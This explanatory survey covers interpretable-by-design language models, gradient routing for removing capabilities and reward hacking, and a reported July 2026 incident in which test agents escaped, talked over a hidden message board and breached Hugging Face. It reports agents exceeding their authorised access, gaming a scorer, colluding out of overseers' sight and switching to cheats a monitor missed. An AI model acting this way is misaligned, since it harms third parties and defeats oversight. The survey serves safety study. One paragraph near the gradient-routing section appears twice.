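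*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design with no remainder, in which every prediction had to pass through concepts. When Guide Labs later compared the two designs in a smaller model, the one without a remainder was clearly worse at predicting text. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, against 36% with the remainder. Guide Labs kept the remainder, giving up some transparency to avoid a loss of capability.

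### Keeping concepts tied to their labels

The training labels show that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, but not at which token. The model therefore combines its estimates for the individual tokens:

chance that the passage contains the concept = 1 − Π(1 − kₜ)

Here kₜ is the concept's activation at token t. For three tokens with activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. Training raises this number if the passage has the label and lowers it otherwise. A separate penalty applies when the discovered concepts duplicate the labelled ones.

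Because the model is also trained to predict text, a concept can stop matching its label. Early in training, Guide Labs substitutes the correct labels for the model's own estimates, then does so less often as the estimates improve. In a small trial, the company compared eventually stopping the substitution with continuing it half the time. Capability was the same either way, but the concepts' names fit better when the substitution continued. Another language model rated how well each name matched the tokens the concept made more likely, and the average rating reached about 3.7 out of 5 with continued substitution but stalled near 2.6 without it.

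This is a serious risk for anyone who relies on the labels, because they can stop fitting while every capability test looks normal. But the match can survive once the model has learned it. Guide Labs phased out the correct labels in the last stage of Steerling-8B's training, and the finished model scored 3.77.

### How much capability the concepts cost

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code. In the June paper, the company compares it with six open models on seven benchmarks of common sense, knowledge and mathematics. One of these, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems, and leaving it out changes the picture:

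| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average score | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The company says Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of these models on average and is ahead of those with comparable training budgets. It beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall, but only because of GSM8K, where it scored 44.4% and they scored 13.1% and 17.4%. Steerling-8B scored 14.0% before a final stage of training with more mathematics and code, so its lead probably comes more from the choice of data than from the concepts. LLaDA, another diffusion model, scored ten points higher with about twice the compute.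 All six competitors date from 2023 to early 2025, and most of their scores come from their developers' own reports.

For a fairer test, Guide Labs trained ordinary and diffusion models of various sizes with and without the concept module. The models with concepts had a slightly higher loss, and the gap did not grow with compute. The company concludes that interpretability worsens performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale.

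That conclusion extends well beyond the direct comparison. The models without concepts used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and those with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and 3.09 × 10²⁰, so the two ranges overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times as many as the largest of these models, and the paper includes no version of it without concepts. Guide Labs used the small models to forecast a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This shows that the company can predict roughly how well a model with concepts will perform, but it doesn't show how well the same model would have done without them.

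There is still good reason to expect that the penalty won't grow in larger models. The list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the network gets bigger, so the concept module's share of the weights falls from about 89% in the smallest model to about 4% in Steerling-8B.

### Concept quality in larger models

More surprisingly, Guide Labs claims that interpretability improves along with capability. It measured how accurately its models detect labelled concepts, how little the labelled and discovered concepts overlap, how much of the output comes from concepts, and how well concepts match their names. All four measures improved with compute. Steerling-8B's concepts overlapped less than the company expected from its small models, but they contributed slightly less to the output and matched their names slightly less well.

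The trends are noisy, and compute explains only about 50% to 73% of the variation between models. In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues found that concept detection stayed flat as models grew. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data. Larger models kept concepts more distinct and learned them more reliably, while more data brought the models' concepts closer to human ones.

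More training did not always help Steerling-8B, though. The overlap between labelled and discovered concepts rose sharply in the last third of its main training run. The match between concepts and names peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell. Guide Labs changed the penalty on overlap for the final stage, which reduced it by 19%.

All four measures concern the concept module, which comes after 32 ordinary transformer layers. They support the claim that the module works better in larger models, but they can't show that the layers before it also become easier to understand.

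### Steering towards a concept

A user steers Steerling-8B towards a concept by adding that concept's direction to the hidden state at several layers while the model is writing. The direction resembles the steering vector in the triage experiment, except that the model learned it in training and uses it to calculate scores. The change still passes through the remaining layers, so a user can't determine its effect from the exact calculation at the end.

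Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model judged how strongly each concept appeared and how well the text read. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The test compared steering only with an unsteered model, so it did not show whether asking for the topic would have worked just as well.

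The June paper added that comparison, using 72 concepts and scores from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean, 2cq/(c + q), which is low if either the concept score c or the quality score q is low:

| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, topic described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
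| After main training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Finished model, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before the final stage of training, steering the model toward a concept brought it out more strongly than a prompt did, but made the text worse. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. Guide Labs attributed both problems to the model having been trained without injected concepts.

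The researchers then added four short training phases in which they injected concepts and rewarded the model for activating them and using words typical of them. This did not reduce the model's general capability. In a smaller experiment, the extra phases raised the quality score from 0.989 to 1.139, but the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244. Steering the finished model worked about as well overall as prompting the earlier one, though the finished model might also respond better to prompts.

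Guide Labs had built every concept into the path to the output, but many still could not be used for steering, and the company had to train for control separately. Designing a component to be readable therefore does not guarantee that intervening on it will reliably steer the model.

### Suppressing a concept

Suppression has a complication of its own. A concept raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others, so subtracting all its contributions also promotes the tokens it was holding down. When the researchers suppressed a concept for publishing in this way, they made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. Their solution is to subtract only the positive contributions:

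new score = old score − s × max(0, a)

Here a is how strongly the concept's direction favours the token, and s is the suppression strength. The method also pushes the hidden state away from the concept in earlier layers.

In the main safety test, which Guide Labs ran and reported in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Steerling-8B gave harmful answers to 80% of requests about weapons, self-harm and other dangerous subjects. With concept control, the figure fell to 29%. Guide Labs says this was better than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples, but the fine-tuned model was a version of LLaMA-8B, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from differences between the models.

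Besides removing dangerous concepts, the researchers used "concept control" to make the model refuse harmful requests. They copied the pattern of concepts behind the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposed it on the model's response. This would presumably work on harmless requests too, so a developer would need to know which requests are harmful to use it safely. The company gives no rate of mistaken refusals. Even with the intervention, almost three in ten requests still produced harmful answers.

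Outside evidence is scarce and less favourable. When Basu and colleagues edited Steerling-8B's concepts in their triage experiment, the edits removed more correct detections than they added, and editing random concepts worked about as well. Their scoring had problems, and recognising a medical hazard is harder than changing the subject of a text. But the experiment tested whether the edits improve decisions, which is closer to what a safety team would need.

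Guide Labs also offers to trace each output to similar passages in the training data. The company's March post describes these passages as the sources of harmful answers, but the June paper claims only that the model represents the passages and the output similarly. In one of the company's examples, tracing a statement that Barack Obama was the 44th president leads to a page about Abraham Lincoln. Tracing could help someone find suspicious training data, but it doesn't show that removing a passage would change the answer.

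### What a label can leave out

The most basic objection, raised in a discussion post with the same title as the announcement, *Steerling-8B*, is that training a model's activations to match labels means training against a detector. The model might then look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

Guide Labs can answer part of this. The score is calculated from the concept activations, so changing an activation changes the score by a known amount. This is an advantage over an ordinary probe, which may read information the model never uses. But it doesn't show that an activation's label is complete. The June paper gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The calculation would correctly predict the effect of suppressing this concept, but the developer would also be suppressing information about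 gender, which the label doesn't mention. A developer could look for such leakage by testing whether the "sports" activation predicts gender among passages that are all about sport.

An accurately labelled concept can also appear too late in the computation to explain much. The transformer may have selected "attorney" before the concept module represents that choice as tenancy law. In one of the company's examples, a user asks about putting all their savings into one stock, and the model recommends diversifying. The leading concepts include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". These describe the answer's topic but not the reasoning behind the recommendation, and dishonest advice to buy the stock could involve the same concepts.

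Guide Labs defines inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions, such as how much a concept contributed to an output, and explicitly does not claim that every neuron is understandable. This position is consistent, but many safety questions concern the parts of the model that the guarantee doesn't cover. For example, a plan to deceive someone may form in the first 32 layers and reach the concept module only as a choice of words.

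Some useful concepts may have no human label. Steerling-8B has three times as many discovered concepts as labelled ones, and people still have to interpret the discovered ones after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* demonstrates how people can try to do this from the tokens each concept promotes most. If a concept affects many tokens slightly, or matters only in combination with others, that list of tokens may not be informative. The labelled concepts are also limited. They come mainly from the topics of training passages, so they are better suited to finding text about fraud than to detecting an intention to commit it.

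Guide Labs hopes that future libraries will adapt and let users define their own concepts. The company also suggests rewarding models based on which concepts they use to make decisions. That would put much more pressure on the labels' accuracy than Steerling-8B's training did, because a model could earn the reward by changing what its concepts represent instead of how it decides.

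## Gradient routing: setting aside parameters so that a capability can be removed

Guide Labs chose tens of thousands of concepts in advance but still needed extra training before people could steer Steerling-8B with many of them. Gradient routing is more modest. Before training, a developer picks a subject or behaviour that may need to be removed from the model and sets aside some of the network's parameters (weights) for it. During training, much of what the model learns about it goes into those weights. The developer can later remove that learning by deleting the weights, without knowing how they work.

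### How a mask controls where a network learns

A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves each weight w the opposite way:

w ← w − η × g

Here g is the weight's number in the gradient, and η sets the size of the step. Gradient routing adds a mask m, whose value depends on the kind of text the model is learning from:

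w ← w − η × m × g

If m is 1, the weight learns as usual. If m is 0, the weight still helps make the prediction but doesn't change.

Take a network with four weights, all starting at zero, and two inputs. For cookery text, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. For virology text, it is the other way round. The output is

y = (w₁ + w₃)x₁ + (w₂ + w₄)x₂

and should be 2 for cookery and 4 for virology. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by that weight's input. The weights w₂ and w₄ therefore always get the same gradient, and ordinary training raises them together until each is 2.

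Now suppose that cookery text may change only w₁ and w₂, and virology text only w₃ and w₄. On the first virology example the output is 0, so the error is −4. With η = 0.1, w₄ rises to 0.4 and w₂ stays at 0. Here are the results once training has finished:

| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | Cookery output | Virology output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ordinary training, w₃ and w₄ deleted | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
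| Gradient routing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient routing, w₃ and w₄ deleted | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Deleting two weights after ordinary training halves both the virology and cookery outputs, but deleting them after gradient routing removes the virology output and leaves the cookery output unchanged. Real subjects are harder to separate, because virology papers also contain ordinary English, chemistry and statistics.

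### The experiments of 2024

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. They first trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, with the digits 0 to 4 in one half and 5 to 9 in the other. A second network, given only the half for 5 to 9, could not reconstruct images of 0 to 4. In a small language model, they routed the word "California" to a single position in the residual stream. After training, the words most closely tied to that position also included Oregon, Colorado and Texas, which they had not routed.

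In their largest test, the researchers used a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the set-aside weights raised the loss by 1.9 on general text and by 1.7 on text about biological hazards. The researchers then repaired the model with some general training and retrained it on two passages about biological hazards. The loss on such text stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. This suggested that the method had removed something specific, but two passages are very little to relearn a subject from.

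### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

In December 2025, researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme published an improved version called selective gradient masking. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the original method blocked gradients at a neuron's output, which also changed what earlier layers learned. Theirs calculates the whole gradient as usual and then discards the numbers for weights that shouldn't change. It treats text in three ways:

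| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Set-aside weights |
| Labelled as something else | General weights | General weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second rule gives the model practice at working without the set-aside weights. An earlier experiment shows why this practice might matter. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) used gradient masks to confine memorised passages to certain neurons. Their model did worse than an ordinary one even before they removed those neurons. As training went on, its performance on new text also depended more on those neurons.

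Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, 3.7% of which were about biology. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. An automatic classifier assigned each article a single topic, so articles on medicine or chemistry could still contain unlabelled biology.

They compared the result with models trained from scratch on filtered data. A weak filter removed only biology articles, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. They also tried RMU, which takes a finished model and scrambles its internal representations of an unwanted subject. They converted the losses into a compute penalty to make them easier to interpret. A penalty of 30% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 30% less computing.

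| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related sciences | Penalty on general knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| RMU | – | – | – | 50 |

The last column shows how much retraining each model needed to match an ordinary model's biology loss, using a mixture that was half biology. RMU's model needed 13 million tokens of biology and the masked model 92 million, seven times as many. RMU had evidently hidden most of the knowledge rather than removed it. The masked model took as long to recover as one that had never seen the articles, although its biology loss fell quickly at first, so some of the removal was probably shallow. Its recovery was also slow partly because the model was slightly worse in general. When the researchers compared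 it with filtered models of equal general ability, it took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one.

The loss of general ability looks small at 5%, but the filtered models improved on general knowledge because they spent the same computing budget on other articles. Compared with the weak filter, masking did 4 percentage points better at removing biology but 15 points worse on general knowledge and 31 worse on related sciences. Shilov and colleagues prefer to compare models at the same level of general performance, and in that comparison the masked model always knew less biology. A developer with a fixed budget might still choose the filter. Shilov and colleagues reply that a much larger model could learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter misses.

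Masking could also let one training run produce both a full model for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. The main experiment did not achieve this. The model had a penalty of 85% on biology even before deletion, so trusted users would have received a model that was poor at biology. When the researchers set aside more weights and relaxed the masks, the penalty before deletion was only 30%, but removal was less complete, with a penalty of 88% after deletion.

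### Larger models with several removable subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026) takes up the idea of one model for several kinds of user. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues wrote it at AE Studio, a technology company, in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. Training on text about that subject always updates its module, but only sometimes updates the general weights.

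Researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject has its own module that can be on or off, so a single training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its subject, and held up about as well against retraining on half a million tokens. The researchers also applied an unlearning method to a finished model, but retraining mostly reversed its effect.

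Their measure, the compute ratio, is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to perform equally well. In a trial on children's stories, the ratio averaged 0.95 for topics left on and was 0.61 for one of the topics switched off. A filtered model scored 0.65 on the same missing topic. Both ratios for the missing topic are high because most of what a model needs to predict a story about a deadline is ordinary English. This is a weakness of measuring removal by prediction, since a developer could not tell from a ratio of 0.61 on virology papers whether the model could still help someone make a pathogen.

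A simpler method is to train the model on filtered data, then train a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject. This did as well as GRAM when every text was labeled correctly. When several subjects were turned on at once, the adapters interfered with one another and GRAM did better.

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and larger models without virology fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. However, the researchers point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which is what matters to someone who wants to misuse one. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

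According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. Nobody yet knows whether the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant would strengthen or weaken the separation.

### Why unlabelled examples may collect in the same place

Gradient routing is most useful when developers can't label every dangerous document, because if they could, they could leave those documents out. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. With a filter, the model would have learned from all of those tokens. With gradient routing, the model after deletion did only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens,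 or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation they call absorption. Once the set-aside weights have learned something useful from labelled text, they also help predict similar unlabelled text. This reduces the remaining error, so the general weights have less to learn.

Suppose labelled virology text has raised w₄ to 3 in the four-weight network, which then trains on unlabelled virology text with no mask. The output is 1 too low, and w₂ and w₄ share the correction equally, ending at 0.5 and 3.5. Deleting w₄ leaves a virology output of 0.5 instead of 4. If a filter had discarded the labelled text instead, the network would have learned the full output of 4 from the unlabelled text.

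In a larger network, the set-aside weights may also take more than an equal share. The gradient for a connection leaving a neuron is proportional to the neuron's activation. If a set-aside neuron responds to virology with an activation of 3 and a general neuron with 0.1, the first neuron's connection gets an update 30 times as large, other things being equal.

There is good evidence that gradient routing has an advantage when labels are missing. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half their data, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found the same advantage in 2024. They also tested a design in which each text passes through only one specialised module per layer, and removal failed when labels were missing. This fits the explanation, because a module that takes no part in a prediction can't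 reduce that prediction's error.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Shilov and colleagues measured gradients in a finished model and found that Spanish text produced much larger updates in the set-aside weights than English text did. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the general weights, which is hard to reconcile with so little leakage. Roland and colleagues did not test the mechanism directly. Ward, Hu and colleagues report in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026) that they did not see a strong separation of gradients in exploratory experiments, and they call their evidence for absorption weak.

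The missing labels in the Spanish and half-labelled tests were also chosen at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss documents that differ from the ones it catches, such as a dangerous protocol written in coded language. The set-aside weights may have learned little that helps predict the missed documents.

### Deciding in advance what to remove

Cloud and colleagues argue that developers need not fully understand a network if they can control the mechanisms behind a few safety-critical properties. The experiments partly support this. Roland and colleagues could delete a virology module without knowing what any of its neurons did, whereas Basu and colleagues had to search a finished model for something to edit. Gradient routing can therefore give developers a place to intervene with very little transparency. They know which text trained the module, but they have to test what deleting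 it does. Cloud and colleagues also suggest monitoring a module and treating strong activity as a sign that the model is using the capability.

But developers have to choose the subjects before training. If they discover a year later that a model is dangerously good at something else, there is no module for it. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a partial solution. Each source, such as a single article, gets its own combination of neurons from a shared pool, so developers can decide after training which sources to switch off. Switching off a source largely removes facts that appeared only in that source, but the method is less suited to removing a skill that the model learned from thousands of articles.

 

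But developers have to choose the subjects before training. If they later discover that a model is dangerously good at something else, there is no module for it that they can remove. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a partial solution. Each source, such as a single article, gets its own combination of neurons from a shared pool, so a developer can decide after training which sources to switch off. Switching off an article largely removes facts that appeared only there, but the method is less suited to removing a skill that the model learned from thousands of articles.

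Some dangerous subjects may also be too entangled with harmless ones to separate. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so deleting a module narrow enough to spare medicine may leave dangerous knowledge in the model. Deletion can't stop a user from pasting the missing information into a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have this weakness, as filtering does, and they present it as one layer of defence among several.

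### From knowledge to dispositions such as deception

A disposition is harder to isolate in a model than knowledge of a subject, because no collection of documents corresponds to it. Cloud and colleagues made a first attempt in 2024 with a simulated agent on a five-by-five grid. They wanted it to walk to a diamond and avoid a ghost, but they could only sometimes see which one it had reached, and the agent could tell when they could see. When they penalised it for reaching the ghost, it learned to avoid the ghost only under observation. With gradient routing, they trained one module for each destination and then relied on the diamond module. When they could observe 5% of the squares, this worked about as well as the other methods did with 30%.

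Ward and colleagues tried the same approach on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles where it also had to return the program that checked its answer. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, by removing a rule from the check, or by changing the puzzle. Their monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

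When they penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped doing it and instead removed a rule in about 26% of its attempts. Wong and colleagues met the same problem when they trained against monitors. Gradient routing avoids this problem by leaving the reward unchanged. A flagged attempt earns its usual reward but updates only the set-aside weights, so the model gains nothing by evading the monitor. The model cheated in up to 38% of attempts before those weights were deleted and hardly ever cheated in any way afterwards. Its solve rate after deletion was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

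This result doesn't show that deletion removes cheating the monitor can't detect, because the model was already earning its reward by the first method and never took up the other two. Experiments with a much smaller model are more informative. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed" to an answer, and the monitor missed "indeed". When penalized, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently. Across six such tasks, gradient routing reduced cheating, including forms the monitor missed, more than any other method the researchers tried.

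They also trained Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The advantage was unclear without such a prompt, and the researchers trained only one model with each method.

Deception would be harder to remove, and none of these experiments tested it. The monitor would have to catch some deceptive attempts during training, and the set-aside weights would have to learn something from them that also covers the attempts the monitor missed. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that cheating can remain after the weights are deleted when this doesn't happen. It might not happen with deception, because a crude lie about a test result may have little in common with a careful omission.

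Honest work also needs many of the abilities that deception uses. A model that helps people recognise scams has to work out what a victim believes and what would mislead them. A developer would therefore want to remove the inclination to deceive and keep the ability. After removing knowledge of virology, a developer can check that it has gone by asking the model questions, but a model that still had both the inclination and the ability to deceive might pass a test of its honesty.

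The set-aside weights learn a behaviour only while they are switched on, so the developer has to let the model misbehave during training. This is harmless in an arithmetic puzzle but would be much riskier for an agent that practises on real computer systems.

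## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: a monitor that was not running

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents wrote down much of what they were doing and why. OpenAI already had monitors that could read this kind of text but had not switched them on for these tests.

### What the agents did

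OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one particular flaw. The company wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it ran them without some of the safeguards it uses for customers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it.

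Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks, which made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a shared internal service and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

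The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. Their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they got the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so they gained nothing.

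Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

The agents' reasoning was often frank. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but that it served the goal. Another called it "clearly unethical" and refused to join. But once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board quickly joined it.

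### Whether the monitor would have caught it

OpenAI states that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have "paged our security team more than a day before" the breach. Hugging Face's servers first disclosed confidential data early on 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came around midday on 19 July, more than eight days later. If OpenAI is right, the monitor would have alerted it at least nine days earlier.

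The claim is plausible because there were so many agents that the monitor did not need to be very accurate to raise the alarm. More than 50 joined the message board within hours of the first message. If its misses were independent, a monitor that caught only one in ten agents would have had a 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, chance of flagging at least one of the first 50. The misses would not have been fully independent, since the agents shared a model and often wrote in similar ways.

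OpenAI's statement still calls for caution because it is about the monitor in use in late August, not the one in use in early July. During its investigation, the company used hindsight to improve its monitors' recognition of this sort of behaviour, and it doesn't report how the earlier version would have performed. It also gives no false-alarm rate. With tens of thousands of agents running, a rate of 1% would have produced hundreds of alerts. Wijk and colleagues did not test the claim because they had agreed with OpenAI to leave the effectiveness of safeguards out of their investigation.

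OpenAI had a good reason to turn off its cybersecurity classifiers, which block hacking and would have spoiled a test of hacking ability. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and sends alerts, because such a monitor doesn't make the agent less capable. According to OpenAI's technical report, the monitor wasn't running because the company had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research workloads.

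Two other safeguards besides the missing monitor might have helped. In a test built after the incident, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT reduced the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. OpenAI had developed these controls for its products but had not extended them to its own experiments.

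In *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the blogger James Henry disputes a physicist's claim that the incident showed that monitoring doesn't work, pointing out that OpenAI had not tried it. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the research model's activations during or after the attack either. Henry wants developers to read both a model's text and its activations, but accepts that the tools for reading activations are still poorly suited to agents that work for days. In this case, reading the text would probably have been enough.

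### From a readable signal to a safe outcome

A readable signal prevents harm only if someone collects it, recognises what it means and tells a person with the authority to act, who must then act in time. Several of these links failed before the attack on Hugging Face:

| Link | What happened |
|---|---|
| The signal exists | Agents described their plans in their reasoning and messages |
| Someone collects it | OpenAI stored the reasoning, but no monitor read it at the time |
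| Someone recognises it | Staff and security tools noticed parts of the activity, but not its full significance |
| It reaches someone with authority | Leaders of the response in early July did not know about the message board |
| Someone acts in time | OpenAI let the tests continue in June and restarted them in July |

If pᵢ is the chance that link i holds, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of a safe outcome is

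P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

With five links that each hold 90% of the time, P is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Making the reasoning perfectly readable would raise p₁ to 1 and P to 66%. But if nobody collects the signal, p₂ and P are both 0, however readable the reasoning is. The formula covers one route to safety, and OpenAI had others, such as security alerts and staff who noticed something odd.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several times when these other routes also failed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. This information did not reach the leaders who handled the problem in July.

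On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious network activity. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service. They rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board, and the tests resumed two days later. By 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the old one, and later found that unauthorised communication had become more serious during training. Rebuilding the service fixed a security flaw but did not address this tendency.

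The June alert is the best reason to doubt that a chain-of-thought monitor would have been enough. The responders identified the right test and much of what the agents were doing, but they let the test continue. They might have responded the same way to another alert. The agents' written reasoning could have made the danger clearer, but someone would still have had to decide that the danger justified stopping the test.

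OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the test in June if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, because the activity was real. The company also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. These measures address the specific failures in July, but they depend on models continuing to write informative reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra, released a week after OpenAI announced the measures, writes less of it.

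### Amodei's hope and Nanda's doubts

A monitor that reads text can't catch a model that leaves out the incriminating part. Interpretability might, because it examines the model's computation directly. Dario Amodei argued for this approach in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped developers would one day scan a model for signs of deception or power-seeking, much as a doctor uses an MRI, then treat the problem and scan again. He set Anthropic the goal of being able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

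Amodei had some evidence that this might work. In an experiment at Anthropic, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. But these teams knew the model had a flaw. A developer checking a new model would not know whether it had one, and would have to decide when to stop looking.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied in May 2025 with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). The post criticises an argument Nanda used to accept, that only interpretability can reveal whether a clever model is deceptive, because the model can say whatever its developers want to hear but would have much more trouble faking its internal computation. Nanda later acknowledged that Amodei had not claimed that only interpretability could do this.

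Nanda agrees that a model's behaviour is unreliable evidence, but thinks interpretability has equally serious problems. Researchers can miss important concepts because of superposition and errors in their tools. The hardest problem is proving a negative. Researchers who find no mechanism for deception may have missed one, and it is unclear whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough.

One reader suggested that, to get around this, researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another replied that existing explanations account for far less than that, even in the tiny parts of models they cover. Nanda added that a very capable system might hide something in a part that people wrongly thought they understood. If the suggestion worked, researchers could use their understanding of a model to control it, but this is far beyond current methods.

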